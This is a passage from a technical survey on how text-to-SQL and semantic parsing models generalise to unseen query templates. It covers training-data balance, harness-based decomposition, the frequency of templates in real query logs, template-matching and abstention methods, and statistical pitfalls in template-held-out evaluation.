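| 1 million, random sample | 85.0 | 37.7 |
| 5,000, balanced by template | 83.4 | 41.4 |
| 60,000, balanced by template | 85.7 | 43.1 |

Five thousand balanced examples were at least as useful as a million random ones; the 3.7-point difference between them is about as large as the variation between runs. The balanced examples doubled accuracy on unseen templates but added only two points on the random split, so testing only on the random split would have missed most of the benefit.

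Balanced training data also changed the types of error. In a sample of predictions, structural errors made up 30% of the mistakes after training on 5,000 random examples and none after training on 5,000 balanced ones. Most of the remaining errors were mismatches between the question and the query, such as an invented name or a missing sorting step. The more varied data seems to have helped the model build valid queries, but helped it much less to match the query to the question.

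Even the best score on unseen templates is half the score on the random split. The models trained on a million random examples succeeded on almost exactly the same templates as those trained on 5,000 balanced ones, about 40% of the templates in the development set. This fits the finding that a template's difficulty depends mostly on the query and the training data.

Balancing templates requires a source of extra templates, which here was a hand-built grammar. Using an existing method to recombine pieces of the original training questions gave no improvement (19.7%). *Structurally Diverse Sampling for Sample-Efficient Training and Comprehensive Evaluation* (2022) extends balancing to test sets, so that common structures don't dominate the score.

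Variety is most useful when developers don't know which queries users will need. If they have a good idea, they can choose similar training data. *Do LLMs Align with My Task?* (2025) measures how closely the distribution of SQL patterns in a training set matches that of the target queries. Fine-tuning on well-matched data made small and mid-sized language models much more accurate, while poorly matched data helped little or even made them less accurate. The last result agrees with what happened to Gemma-4-12B on half-new questions.

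### Larger models

In 2022, Qiu and colleagues found that increasing a model's size did not reliably close the gap. They tested pretrained models on COGS, CFQ, calendar requests and several splits of GeoQuery, including one by template. Except on CFQ, when they fine-tuned all the weights, larger models usually did no better on new combinations and sometimes did worse.

The effect of model size depended on how the model was adapted. Accuracy improved consistently with size when the model's weights stayed fixed and the prompt included a few examples. But on most splits, a prompted model with 540 billion parameters did worse than a much smaller fine-tuned one. Training only a few added parameters gave a better trend with size than full fine-tuning, and sometimes higher accuracy at the same size.

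Larger models made fewer syntax errors, measured by unbalanced brackets. With full fine-tuning, however, they were also more likely to copy training queries, which counteracted this improvement. Patel and colleagues found similar overfitting on SCAN with much smaller networks. The larger of these networks generalised worse, but less so when the training data contained more verbs.

In at least one SQL comparison, the ranking of prompted and fine-tuned models has since changed. Even without examples, Gemini-3.8-Flash did far better on half-new questions than a small Qwen model fine-tuned on the bank of approved queries. The two models differ in far more than size, so this doesn't prove that scale closed the gap. But the 2022 results are now a poor guide to what prompted models can do.

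### Examples that cover the missing parts

A prompted model can only imitate the examples it receives, and systems usually choose those that most resemble the question. For an unseen template, these examples may lack a condition that the query needs. Suppose the Orders dataset contains no count by year and a user asks "How many orders were placed in 2023?" The most similar training questions all begin "How many orders" but are about a customer, and none has a condition on the year.

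In *Diverse Demonstrations Improve In-context Compositional Generalization*, Levy, Bogin and Berant (2022) choose a set of examples that together contain all the structures the new query should need. For the question about 2023, the examples could be one count by customer and one largest order by year. This substantially improved accuracy on new structures in three datasets, both with prompting alone and in combination with fine-tuning. However, the system has to guess the necessary structures before it writes the query, and a wrong guess can leave the examples without a structure the query needs.

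Qiu and colleagues found that a prompted model's performance depended heavily on the method used to select its examples, especially with large training sets. One of the methods they tested could look at the correct query, which let them estimate how well the model could do with ideal examples.

*Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) describes a method for CFQ in which a language model first splits the question into grammatical phrases, which the system uses to choose examples. The model then solves a series of subproblems from simple to complex, and each answer is added to the prompt for the next. The method was competitive with earlier approaches while using less than 0.1% of CFQ's training data as examples. A simpler version had reached 99.7% accuracy on SCAN.

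Small networks trained from scratch had done badly on the hardest CFQ splits despite seeing far more examples. The large model already knew English grammar, so the decomposition doesn't account for the whole difference. But its success with so few examples suggests that a model doesn't need to see most combinations if it can handle the parts one at a time.

### Hiding everything except the current step

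A language model that solves a problem step by step normally has the question and all its earlier work in its context. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a model generalises better with less in its context. Their recursive model opens a separate, empty context for each subproblem, solves it there and returns only the answer.

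One small Transformer trained on the full record of calculations for expressions such as `add(square(double(2)), 1)`, where only the last digit of each result is kept. Another trained on the same calculations cut into separate subproblems. In this example, the subproblems are `double(2)`, which gives 4, `square(4)`, which gives 16 and is kept as 6, and `add(6, 1)`, which gives 7.

| Length of the calculation (1 = the training limit) | Full record visible (%) | Only the current subproblem visible (%) |
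|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 | 99.6–100 | 99.6–100 |
| 1 to 1.25 | 79.0 | 99.3 |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 24.5 | 99.3 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 14.2 | 99.6 |
| 3 to 5 | 10.1 | 92.4 |
| More than 5 | 9.7 | 76.4 |

Guessing a digit at random gives 10% accuracy. A test within the training lengths, the equivalent of a random split, could not have shown a difference between the two models.

Yang and colleagues attribute the collapse to shortcuts. In the full record, a model can find simple patterns that happen to work in training, such as copying a number that tends to appear in a certain place. They assume that learning picks the shortest rule that fits the data. They prove that if this rule is shorter than any rule that uses only the current subproblem, it must give a wrong answer to some subproblem from training once the text around it changes.

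Cutting away the context removes such shortcuts. Write $\Pi(x)$ for the part of a record $x$ that the model can see. A recursive model that fits its training data is correct on any new record $x'$ for which

$$\Pi(x') = \Pi(x) \text{ for some } x \text{ in training}$$

The guarantee covers a completely new larger problem only if each visible part is familiar. In a query, it would cover a new combination of known conditions but not a first use of `MIN`.

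The approach also adds information that ordinary question-query pairs lack. A training record that handles "how many" as a separate step would remove the ambiguity in the Orders split. However, someone has to supply such records, and it isn't always clear how to divide real questions into steps.

Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, apply a similar idea to large pretrained models. A harness is the program that organises calls to a model, including the text that goes into each call. Their main harness keeps a long document outside the model's prompt, and the model writes code that inspects pieces of the document and sends them to fresh copies of the model. Zhang and colleagues call a task "locally in-distribution" if each call receives a familiar kind of problem, even though the whole task is new.

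They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning on short versions of six tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. The model on its own often scored higher in training, but not correspondingly higher on the long versions. With the harness, results on long versions closely followed those in training. Training also transferred between subjects when the solution method was the same, for example from comparing writing styles to finding similar mathematics problems.

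A harness that could run code but not call further copies of the model did well on tasks that a short program can solve. It did worse on tasks whose parts required judgement, such as labelling hundreds of questions by type. On parts that had correct labels, the model's accuracy was similarly high in training and test, which supports the explanation that the model was reusing skills it already had.

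Zhang and colleagues then trained a 27-billion-parameter model on artificial exercises that imitate single steps inside the harness. On eight difficult benchmarks, it did 26.9% better on average than the original model in the same harness, while using about half as many tokens. Earlier work by He and colleagues found that training on single operations hardly helped with sequences of them. One possible reason for the difference is that a harness passes results between steps in code, so the model doesn't have to keep track of them.

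These tasks vary in length or subject, but none involves an unseen SQL or SPARQL template. Queries are also usually short. The results are most relevant to questions that a system could answer with several simple queries instead of one complicated one.

### Missing templates in chemistry

One test outside databases comes from chemistry and uses more data than most of the query experiments. To make a molecule, chemists look for simpler molecules that react to produce it. In *Reaction precedents extend retrosynthetic prediction beyond training coverage*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to propose these starting molecules, using up to 2.71 million recorded reactions. A reaction template describes the core chemical change in a reaction, and many molecules can fit the same template.

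The model receives each target molecule along with five recorded reactions that produce similar molecules. Sun and colleagues removed about half of the templates in the test sets from both the training data and the collection that supplies these examples. After training, they put the missing reactions back into the collection without changing the model. No target molecule in the test sets is a product in the training data. The table shows the percentage of first answers that exactly match the recorded starting molecules, averaged over three choices of withheld templates.

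| Test reactions | Templates | Restricted collection | Full collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2024 | In training | 69.9 | 68.5 |
| 2001–2024 | Withheld from training | 13.0 | 58.0 |
| 2025 | In training | 38.2 | 34.6 |
| 2025 | Withheld from training | 4.9 | 23.1 |

The template gap shrank from 57 points to about 11 on the older reactions and from 33 to about 12 on those from 2025, with a small loss on familiar templates. Accuracy on rare templates, those with at most 100 recorded reactions, rose by 37 points on the older set and by 8 on the newer one.

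However, a template that is back in the collection is unseen only in that the model was not trained on it. The model can often find a reaction of the right kind among its five examples and adapt it, much as prompted models do with a similar query. The experiment shows that a model can use an unfamiliar template once it has an example, which is easier than composing the template.

A separate test supports this reading. Sun and colleagues removed every example with the correct template from the prompts of several models, including one trained on all the reactions, and accuracy fell on all three test sets. On the 2025 reactions, Gemini-3.8-Flash scored 35.7% with the usual five examples, 22.9% with none, and 19.4% with five examples that showed similar molecules but had the wrong templates.

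Adding examples can also replace some retraining. A model trained only on reactions from before 2017 improved from 58.6% to 70.7% on the 2001–2024 test set when its collection of examples grew to include later records. A model that trained on all the records but received no examples reached 62.0%, and one that had both reached 72.4%. A company with a bank of approved queries could similarly add one correct query for each new template as it comes up, though someone would still have to write that query.

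## New templates in real workloads and how to detect them

A system's expected accuracy in use depends on how often users' queries require an unseen template, and a record of real queries is the best evidence of this.

### How much a few templates cover

Li and colleagues sorted 20,489 SQL queries from 376 databases into templates, using a hard and a soft masking rule, and measured how often the templates repeat. The table shows how many of the most common templates are needed to cover a given share of the queries.

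| Share of queries covered | Soft templates needed | Hard templates needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 140 (3% of all soft templates) | 306 (5% of all hard templates) |
| 70% | 605 (13%) | 1,616 (24%) |
| 90% | 2,565 (56%) | 4,677 (70%) |
| 100% | 4,587 | 6,699 |

Li and colleagues conclude that templates could replace language models for much of this work because they are cheaper and easier to audit. But a system limited to the 605 most common soft templates would fail on three queries in ten. Adding more templates would help only slowly, because the remaining 6,100 or so queries are spread over 3,982 templates, about 1.5 queries each. Soft templates that occur once are also more complex, averaging 1.1 joins compared with 0.4 for those that occur at least 100 times, so the system would fail much more often on complicated questions than on simple ones. Even with the right template, it would still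 have to choose the right tables and columns.

These counts describe queries already in the collection. The Good–Turing estimate puts the chance that the next query has a new template at roughly the share of past queries whose template occurred only once. That gives 11% under the soft rule and 20% under the hard rule, provided that new queries come from the same mix.

They may not, because none of the queries come from logs of real use. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about a tenth of them, together with their questions, and the rest come from benchmarks, mostly Spider and the harder BIRD. Jivani, Maheshwari and Sarawagi (2025), in *Reliable Answers for Recurring Questions*, point out that such benchmarks don't preserve how often queries recur in practice. When they masked only values, 93% of the questions in Spider's development set shared a template with another question, compared with 9% in BIRD's.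 The repeated Spider templates have almost exactly two questions each, which looks more like a choice by the dataset's creators than a habit of database users. Szlang, Bress and colleagues (2025), in *Workload Insights From The Snowflake Data Cloud*, also found patterns in production queries that standard database benchmarks typically lack.

### What query logs show

Huang, Curino and colleagues (2024), in *Sibyl*, analysed four production logs to forecast future queries. The last column of the table is also the Good–Turing estimate for the next query.

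| Log | Days | Queries | Templates that recur | Queries whose template occurs once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data on Microsoft's products and services | 14 | 2.6 million | 2,157 | 0.1% |
| Jobs on Microsoft's SCOPE query engine | 14 | 6 million | 168,197 | 5.5% |
| Bus-tracking app | 57 | 25 million | 258 | 0.1% |
| Microsoft revenue reports | 32 | 13,300 | 1,143 | 3.1% |

New templates are rare in these workloads, but programs generated most of the queries by filling in parameters. The bus app, for example, can only fill in templates its developers wrote. People who type questions in their own words are likely to need a wider range of templates.

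Jivani and colleagues had a log closer to that situation, containing questions that executives at a large bank sent to its data warehouse administrators, who answered them with SQL. When only values are masked, 30% of the queries have a template that occurs once, and about 22% have one that occurs twice. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next question has a new template is therefore 30%, many times higher than for the bus app.

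The share is higher still for a system that starts with nothing stored. A template with $n$ queries is new on one of those $n$ occasions, so if $f_n$ is the share of queries with such a template, the share that is new on arrival is

$$\sum_n \frac{f_n}{n} = 0.30 + \frac{0.22}{2} + \dots$$

The remaining 48% of queries have templates that occur at least three times, so they add at most 16 percentage points to the share that would be new on arrival. That share is then between 41% and 57%, calculated from template sizes rather than by checking the queries in the order they arrived. Jivani and colleagues estimate that more than half of the queries would find an earlier match.

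The best published figure for how quickly templates change comes from ByteDance. In *Data-Agnostic Cardinality Learning from Imperfect Workloads*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied 30 days of queries from more than 35,000 of its applications. On average, about 18% of a workload's templates each week had not appeared the week before.

The share of queries with a new template could be far below 18%. If 82 old templates had 1,000 queries each and 18 new ones had a single query each, only 0.02% of queries would have a new template. Such uneven use is plausible, because in a fifth of the workloads the most common combination of tables occurred more than 1,000 times as often as the rarest. The comparison also goes back only one week, so a monthly report would count as new every month. Still, the 18% figure shows that a list of templates can go out of date quickly.

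### Expected accuracy in a stable and a changing workload

The expected score in use can be estimated as $(1-v)\,A_{\text{seen}} + v\,A_{\text{unseen}}$, where $v$ is the estimated share of questions that need an unseen template. This estimate is valid only if the same masking rule defines "unseen" in the workload and in the test. For example, the 11% from soft templates can't be combined with scores from a split that masks only values.

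Jivani and colleagues built TeCoD (template-constrained decoding) for recurring questions. If TeCoD finds a stored template that fits the question, the language model may only fill in the template's slots. Otherwise the model writes the query freely. On BIRD questions with a stored template, TeCoD's execution accuracy averages 88% over eight language models. The same models average 68% when they instead receive the three most similar stored questions and their queries as examples. One model used the wrong column even though its example differed from the question only in the county and the numbers.

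On questions without a stored template, accuracy is about 50% when the model is given examples. TeCoD lowers this by 3 to 7 points because it sometimes applies a template that doesn't fit, so 45% is a reasonable estimate of its accuracy on these questions.

For a stable workload like the revenue reports, where $v$ is 3%, TeCoD's expected accuracy is 0.97 × 88 + 0.03 × 45 = 87%.

Now suppose that each week, questions that need a new template replace 3% of those that have a stored one, and nobody adds the new templates to the store. After $t$ weeks, the share of questions with unseen templates is $1 - 0.97^t$.

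| Workload | Unseen share | Examples only | TeCoD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 3% | 67% | 87% |
| Changing, after 12 weeks | 31% | 62% | 75% |
| Changing, after 26 weeks | 55% | 58% | 64% |

TeCoD's accuracy falls by 23 points after half a year of slow change in the workload, although neither of its two test scores has changed. If someone adds each new template within a week, the unseen share stays near 3% and accuracy stays about the same. At the bank's unseen share of 30%, accuracy would be about 75%.

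The scores come from BIRD and the workloads come from other sources, so these results illustrate the method but don't predict any company's accuracy. TeCoD scores higher than plain examples until about 80% of questions need an unseen template.

### Matching questions to stored templates

Finding new templates in a log is easy, since a program can mask each query and look up the resulting template. The forecasting system of Huang and colleagues does this continuously and trains on new templates as they begin to recur. Detecting them is harder in text-to-SQL, where the system has only the question and no correct query yet. Looking up the generated query instead would miss many cases. When every test template in Advising was unseen, 96% of the copying model's outputs still used a template from training, so a lookup would not have flagged them.

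TeCoD therefore compares the new question with stored questions:

1. For each stored template, a language model writes several differently worded questions, and a program masks the values in them.
2. When a user asks something, the system finds the stored question with the most similar embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and takes its template as the candidate.
3. A small model judges whether the user's question fits each of the candidate's wordings. It started as a model for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and Jivani and colleagues trained it further on matching and non-matching questions.
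4. A majority of "yes" judgements accepts the template, and anything else rejects it.

An accepted question follows the same path as in the template lookup baseline, with a language model filling the slots. TeCoD improves on the baseline because it can decline to use a template.

Jivani and colleagues tested the matcher on BIRD questions, about half of which had a stored template. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

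| Method | Finds the right template when it is stored | Rejects every template when none fits | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of embeddings with a cut-off | 63.5 | 82.9 | 73.1 |
| Trained matcher, one wording per template | 87.1 | 87.4 | 87.3 |
| Trained matcher, ten wordings per template | 92.2 | 89.0 | 90.6 |

Most of the rise from 73% to 91% comes from recognising familiar questions more often. Rejection of unfamiliar questions improved by only six points, and the matcher still accepts a stored template for 11% of them. Those answers are certain to be wrong, because the model can't deviate from the accepted template. The extra training was essential, since an inference model without it found the right template for only 31% of the familiar questions.

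How often a rejection is correct depends on the share of unfamiliar questions in the workload. Out of 1,000 questions with $v$ at 3%, 30 are unfamiliar and the matcher rejects 27 of them. It may also reject up to 76 of the 970 familiar ones, so as many as three quarters of its rejections could be false. The exact number is lower, because some of its errors on familiar questions are wrong choices of template. With $v$ at 30%, it would reject 267 unfamiliar questions and at most 55 familiar ones. A false rejection does limited harm, since the language model then writes the query as usual.

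A language model had produced the stored versions of the familiar questions by changing the values and the wording, so the familiar questions were partly artificial. The main result doesn't seem to depend on these generated versions, because TeCoD's execution accuracy was still 84% to 90%, depending on the language model, on 73 BIRD questions whose templates recur naturally.

### When a wrong answer costs more than none

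Execution accuracy treats a wrong answer and a refusal alike. Lee, Chay and colleagues (2024), in *TrustSQL*, score them differently. A correct query earns 1 point, a refusal to answer an answerable question earns 0, and a wrong query costs $c$ points. If a query is correct with probability $p$, answering is worthwhile only if

$$p - (1-p)\,c > 0, \quad\text{which means}\quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

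With a penalty of 1, the system should answer when it is more likely right than wrong. With a penalty of 10, it needs to be at least 91% sure.

The penalty is the same for seen and unseen templates, but it applies far more often to unseen ones. Lee and colleagues divided ATIS, Advising and EHRSQL (questions about hospital records) so that the test sets contain both kinds. The table gives execution accuracy for the largest difficulty group in each dataset, when models could not refuse to answer. GPT-3.5 received eight similar training questions with their queries.

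| Dataset | T5-3B, seen | T5-3B, unseen | GPT-3.5, seen | GPT-3.5, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATIS, medium | 72.9 | 22.0 | 93.1 | 47.5 |
| Advising, medium | 92.4 | 31.0 | 91.7 | 54.0 |
| EHRSQL, hard | 99.2 | 55.2 | 90.6 | 53.7 |

At a penalty of 10, T5-3B gains 0.16 points per question when it answers Advising questions with seen templates and loses 6.6 points per question when it answers those with unseen templates. Answering the first group and refusing the second would give the best score, but this requires a way to tell the two groups apart.

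The detectors that Lee and colleagues tested do this poorly. They used GPT-4o to filter out questions that the database can't answer. All the medium questions in ATIS and Advising are answerable, but the filter let through at least 99% of those with seen templates and only 83% to 84% of those with unseen ones. It therefore wrongly rejected some questions with unseen templates, but passed most of them on to models that got about half or more of them wrong.

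A separate 7-billion-parameter model checked T5-3B's queries for errors. On medium questions with seen templates, it made the right decision about 94% of the time on both ATIS and Advising. With unseen templates, it was right 61% of the time on ATIS and 46% on Advising. Refusing every question with an unseen template would have been right 78% of the time on ATIS and 69% on Advising.

Caution can also lose many correct answers. In one method, GPT-3.5 wrote five queries for each question and answered only if all five agreed. On answerable Advising questions, this reduced wrong answers from 18% to 2%, but correct ones also fell from 82% to 38%. With a penalty of 10 for each wrong answer, the score rose from −96 to 13.5 out of a perfect 100.

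Half of the questions in the full benchmark are unanswerable, and refusing one earns a point, so a system that refuses everything scores 50. At a penalty of 10, only two results across all methods and datasets were higher, and the better one was 51.4. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would probably make fewer errors, but the 91% threshold still applies to them.

### Confidence scores on unseen templates

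A model's own probabilities offer another possible warning. Somov and Tutubalina tested this on the template split of Spider on which GPT-4 reached 86%. For the models they fine-tuned, they measured uncertainty by the entropy of the next-token probabilities, taking the highest value anywhere in the query:

$$u = \max_t H(p_t), \qquad H(p_t) = -\sum_w p_t(w) \log p_t(w)$$

Entropy is near zero when one token has almost all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. A single uncertain token is enough to make the whole query uncertain. For GPT-4, the average log-probability of the tokens was used instead, because the full distribution couldn't be obtained.

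They then fitted a detector that sorts queries into two groups by uncertainty and withholds the less certain group. The table shows the percentages of wrong and correct queries that it withheld. The figures for correct queries are calculated from the reported accuracy before and after withholding. Withholding queries at random would give equal percentages in each pair.

| Model | Template split: wrong withheld | Template split: correct withheld | EHRSQL: wrong withheld | EHRSQL: correct withheld |
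|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large | 62 | 67 | 71 | 5 |
| T5-3B | 61 | 45 | 92 | 12 |
| GPT-4 with examples | 87 | 98 | 79 | 19 |
| Llama 3 8B, adapters trained | 96 | 100 | 55 | 63 |
| Llama 3 8B, all weights trained | 91 | 75 | 69 | 20 |

On the template split, the detector caught 87% of GPT-4's errors but also withheld 98% of its correct queries. Users would have received a correct answer to about 1% of their questions, down from 86%. For three of the five models, the detector withheld a larger share of the correct queries than of the wrong ones.

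A simpler detector with a fixed cut-off worked better for GPT-4, withholding 73% of the wrong queries and 46% of the correct ones, but it withheld every query the two T5 models produced. The main detector's results for the T5 models varied a lot between training runs. Somov and Tutubalina fitted all the detectors on half of the template split's own test data, an advantage that a deployed system would not have.

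EHRSQL is an easier test for a detector because its templates differ less between training and test, and because some of its errors are answers to unanswerable questions. The detector caught these errors more easily than wrong queries for answerable questions. Somov and Tutubalina also tried to convert the uncertainty scores into probabilities that a query is correct. This worked on EHRSQL, but the probabilities remained unreliable on the template split.

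One likely reason is that when a model copies a familiar template, each token follows the previous ones as it did in training, so the probabilities can be high even when the query answers a different question from the one asked.

Lee and colleagues had better results with the same entropy measure and another fine-tuned T5-3B. Their scores imply that, on answerable Advising questions, the measure withheld 79% of the wrong queries and 27% of the correct ones. Their test set mixes seen and unseen templates, whereas every template in Somov and Tutubalina's split is unseen. Uncertainty may therefore help separate familiar questions from unfamiliar ones but reveal little about which unfamiliar ones the model got right. The two experiments also differ in their data and in how they set the cut-off, so a direct test would have to report the measure's results separately for seen and unseen templates.

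## What a template-held-out score can and cannot show

A low score on withheld templates shows that the model did badly on those questions, but the new templates are only one possible reason. The questions may also need longer queries or be harder in other ways, and if they come from only a few templates, the researchers may have drawn difficult ones by chance. A high score needs checking too, because the model may already know the templates from pretraining.

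### Longer queries

In LC-QuAD 2.0's template-held-out split, the test items average 36 words and the training items 16. In the original split, the test items average 18 words and the training items 17. Diallo and Zouaq call these query lengths in one place and question lengths in another. A model might fail on the withheld templates only because it was never trained to write such long queries.

A model's accuracy can fall to zero just because the test outputs are longer than those in training. Generative models mark the end of their output with a special token, and they tend to learn the positions where it occurs in training. *The Devil is in the Detail* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) examines this problem on SCAN, a dataset of commands and action sequences, and cites an earlier experiment in which a model trained on outputs of up to 26 actions got none of the longer ones right. When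 the experimenters ignored the end token and cut each output off at the correct length, 76% were right.

Csordás and colleagues had a Transformer represent word order by the distances between words instead of their absolute positions. In a version that reuses the same weights in every layer, accuracy on the longer outputs rose from 21% to 100%. But when training outputs were limited to 22 actions, the same model reached only 20%. About 80% of the test commands in that split need combinations that the limit removed from training, so a split by length can also be a hidden test of new structure.

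The best remedy is to match the lengths of seen and unseen templates when building the split. For example, a researcher could sort LC-QuAD 2.0's 30 templates by length into six groups of five and withhold one template from each group. For an existing split, cutting outputs off at the correct length is an easy check, but comparing seen and unseen templates at equal query length is better, provided the seen templates include some long queries.

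### Harder templates

Withheld templates can be easier or harder than the rest for reasons unrelated to being withheld. On DBLP-QuAD, one model with no training on the task scored higher on the withheld templates than on the others.

The remedy is to train a second model on other instances of the withheld templates and test it on the same questions. This resembles the comparison that Li, Pourreza and colleagues made with two versions of Qwen. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing models under changed conditions, makes a similar comparison wherever feasible. In its "mixed-to-test" setting, a model is trained on a mixture that includes the test distribution, then tested on that distribution.

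Call the model trained without the withheld templates "out" and the model trained on all templates "mix". Let $S$ be the test questions with seen templates and $U$ those with withheld ones. The template gap then has three parts:

$$A_{\text{out}}(S) - A_{\text{out}}(U) = \underbrace{A_{\text{mix}}(U) - A_{\text{out}}(U)}_{\text{withholding}} + \underbrace{A_{\text{mix}}(S) - A_{\text{mix}}(U)}_{\text{difficulty}} + \underbrace{A_{\text{out}}(S) - A_{\text{mix}}(S)}_{\text{other training changes}}$$

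Suppose the first model scores 85% on seen templates and 45% on withheld ones, while the second scores 84% and 65%. The first model's template gap is 40 points, but withholding the templates accounts for only 20. Another 19 points come from the withheld templates being harder, and 1 from other changes in the training data. The last part should stay small if both models train on the same number of examples.

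This comparison requires training a second model. *WILDS* skips it for two datasets, one with many camera locations and one with many code repositories, because these are divided at random between training and test, so differences in difficulty should roughly average out. The same argument would work for hundreds of templates, but not for six.

### Thousands of questions, six templates

Survey statisticians have a standard correction, the design effect, for samples whose members tend to succeed or fail in groups, as questions from the same template do. If a test set has $n$ questions, with $m$ from each template, its effective sample size is

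$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the within-template correlation, the share of the variation in results that lies between templates. If $\rho$ is 0, every question counts in full, and if it is 1, each template counts as a single question.

LC-QuAD 2.0's split has 3,024 test questions from six templates, or 504 each if the templates are equally common. With $\rho$ at 0.5, the effective sample size is

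$$\frac{3024}{1 + 503 \times 0.5} \approx 12$$

The standard error of Phi-4's 41% accuracy is then 14 points, whereas treating the questions as independent gives 0.9 points. More questions from the same templates wouldn't help, because as $m$ grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of templates divided by $\rho$, which is again 12.

A correlation of 0.5 isn't especially pessimistic. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured 0.74 on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems that a program generates from templates. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses 6,690 multiple-choice questions about equipment maintenance, generated from 118 expert rules, and estimates an effective sample size of about 130, which implies a correlation of about 0.9. With that sample size, the 95% interval for a score near 74% is about ±7.5 points instead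 of ±1. The top three models are within a point of each other, so the benchmark can't rank them. A query dataset would need its own estimate of $\rho$.

Qiu also tested how badly ordinary confidence intervals fail. He drew many sets of 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, using fewer and fewer templates, and checked how often a 95% interval contained the model's score on the whole pool. The last column uses a bootstrap over templates, which repeatedly resamples whole templates and recomputes the score each time.

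| 100 problems drawn from | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Ordinary interval is right | Bootstrap over templates is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 templates | 2.7 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 templates | 3.9 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 templates | 6.6 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 templates | 9.2 | 51% | 85% |

With 10 templates, an ordinary "95%" interval contains the true value about half the time. The bootstrap interval is much better but still too narrow, because 10 templates are too few to estimate well how much templates vary. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a standard minimum of about 50 groups for the usual statistical corrections.

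Researchers with fewer templates can estimate $\rho$ from other data. Qiu estimated it from a pilot set of 15 different source questions and widened the ordinary intervals by $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$. On the sets with repeated templates, the widened intervals contained the true value 93% to 98% of the time. The correction's reliability depends on the metric. When a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, the widened interval for 10 templates contained the true value only 76% of the time.

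Testing more templates is the better solution. A researcher can divide LC-QuAD 2.0's templates into five groups of six and withhold each group in turn, which tests all 30 templates and raises the effective sample size to about 60. The standard error is then 6 points, though this is an approximation because the five models share much of their training data. Drawing a hundred more splits from the same 30 templates would add little. For a 95% interval of 5 points either way, with $\rho$ at 0.5 and accuracy near 50%, a dataset needs about 190 templates.

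A comparison between two models can be more precise than either model's score. If both models answer the same questions, a researcher can take the difference in accuracy on each template and compute the confidence interval from those differences. Difficulty that a template poses for both models cancels out in the difference, so it doesn't widen the interval.

Templates aren't always independent either. GSM-Symbolic has up to three templates for each of 100 original questions, one per difficulty level. Qiu first split the templates separately within each level, so the same original question could appear in both the pilot and held-out sets. The pilot set covered roughly 35 original questions, of which 28 to 37, depending on the draw, were also in the held-out set at another level. Splitting by original question hardly changed his main result, but the overlap could help a model far more if it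 trains on one version of a question. Query datasets have similar families of templates, such as a count by year and the same count with an extra condition.

### Choosing a model with the wrong validation set

Before testing a model, researchers usually choose its settings and stopping point by comparing scores on a validation set. If that set shares its templates with the training data, it may be useless for choosing a model that handles new templates.

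The COGS dataset pairs sentences with logical forms. The original experiments used early stopping, which ends training once the validation score stops improving. The validation sentences followed the training distribution, and any reasonable model soon got nearly all of them right. When Csordás and colleagues removed early stopping from the original code and changed nothing else, accuracy on the withheld cases rose from 35% to 65%. In some of their own runs, early stopping would have chosen a model with less than half the accuracy that further training produced.

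They also compared three ways of scaling the vectors that represent words and positions, which all scored 100% on the validation set but 62%, 78% and 80% on the withheld cases. With early stopping, changing the random seed from 1 to 2 reduced accuracy on the withheld cases to 2.5%. A near-zero score can therefore result from the choice of model, even if the same architecture does well under another setting.

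Csordás and colleagues reached 81% with all their changes, but they had to study the withheld test cases to find out what worked, because COGS has no validation set for such cases. The 81% may therefore be somewhat too high. The rise to 65% is less open to this objection because it came from a single change.

They recommend a validation set for each kind of split. For templates, this means separate groups for training, validation and testing. LC-QuAD 2.0's template-held-out split doesn't seem to have them. Its 24 training templates and six test templates already make up all 30, so the six validation templates must also occur in one of those groups. Their average length of 16 words suggests they come from the training set.

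The choice of validation metric also matters, because accuracy and loss on the generalisation split sometimes rose together on CFQ and COGS. The models got more outputs right but assigned such high probability to their remaining errors that the average loss increased. In those cases, choosing the model with the lowest loss would have selected a less accurate one.

### Splits that rank models differently

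Even with a careful split, a model's score may be a poor guide to its performance on other datasets. Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, trained six types of model on SCAN, COGS, GeoQuery and Spider, which have 18 splits in total. Two of the models, T5 and BART, were pretrained, and Neural-BTG was designed for compositional tasks. The table gives exact match in percent for the two human-written datasets, GeoQuery and Spider.

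| Model | GeoQuery, standard split | GeoQuery, template split | Spider, random split | Spider, template split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, one direction | 74.0 | 46.5 | 33.4 | 1.0 |
| LSTM, both directions | 78.9 | 55.9 | 36.9 | 2.2 |
| Transformer, not pretrained | 82.3 | 56.7 | 42.5 | 4.6 |
| Neural-BTG | 79.0 | 53.5 | 40.1 | 1.9 |
| BART | 89.2 | 77.1 | 32.7 | 21.6 |
| T5 | 92.5 | 91.0 | 68.0 | 39.6 |

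(LSTMs are a type of recurrent network. The Spider scores are lower than Shaw and colleagues' because this version of exact match is stricter.)

The models without pretraining get about half the queries right on GeoQuery's template split and almost none on Spider's. Someone who tested them only on Spider would conclude that they can't handle new templates. BART ranks last of the six models on Spider's random split but second on its template split, so a developer choosing a model by its random-split score would have rejected BART.

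Sun and colleagues used Kendall's $\tau$, which compares the order of every pair of models, to measure how well two splits agree. It is 1 if the splits rank the models identically, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. The average between different splits was 0.22, and only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits reached 0.7. Retraining with new random seeds gave only 0.76 on the same split, so some of the disagreement between splits is noise.

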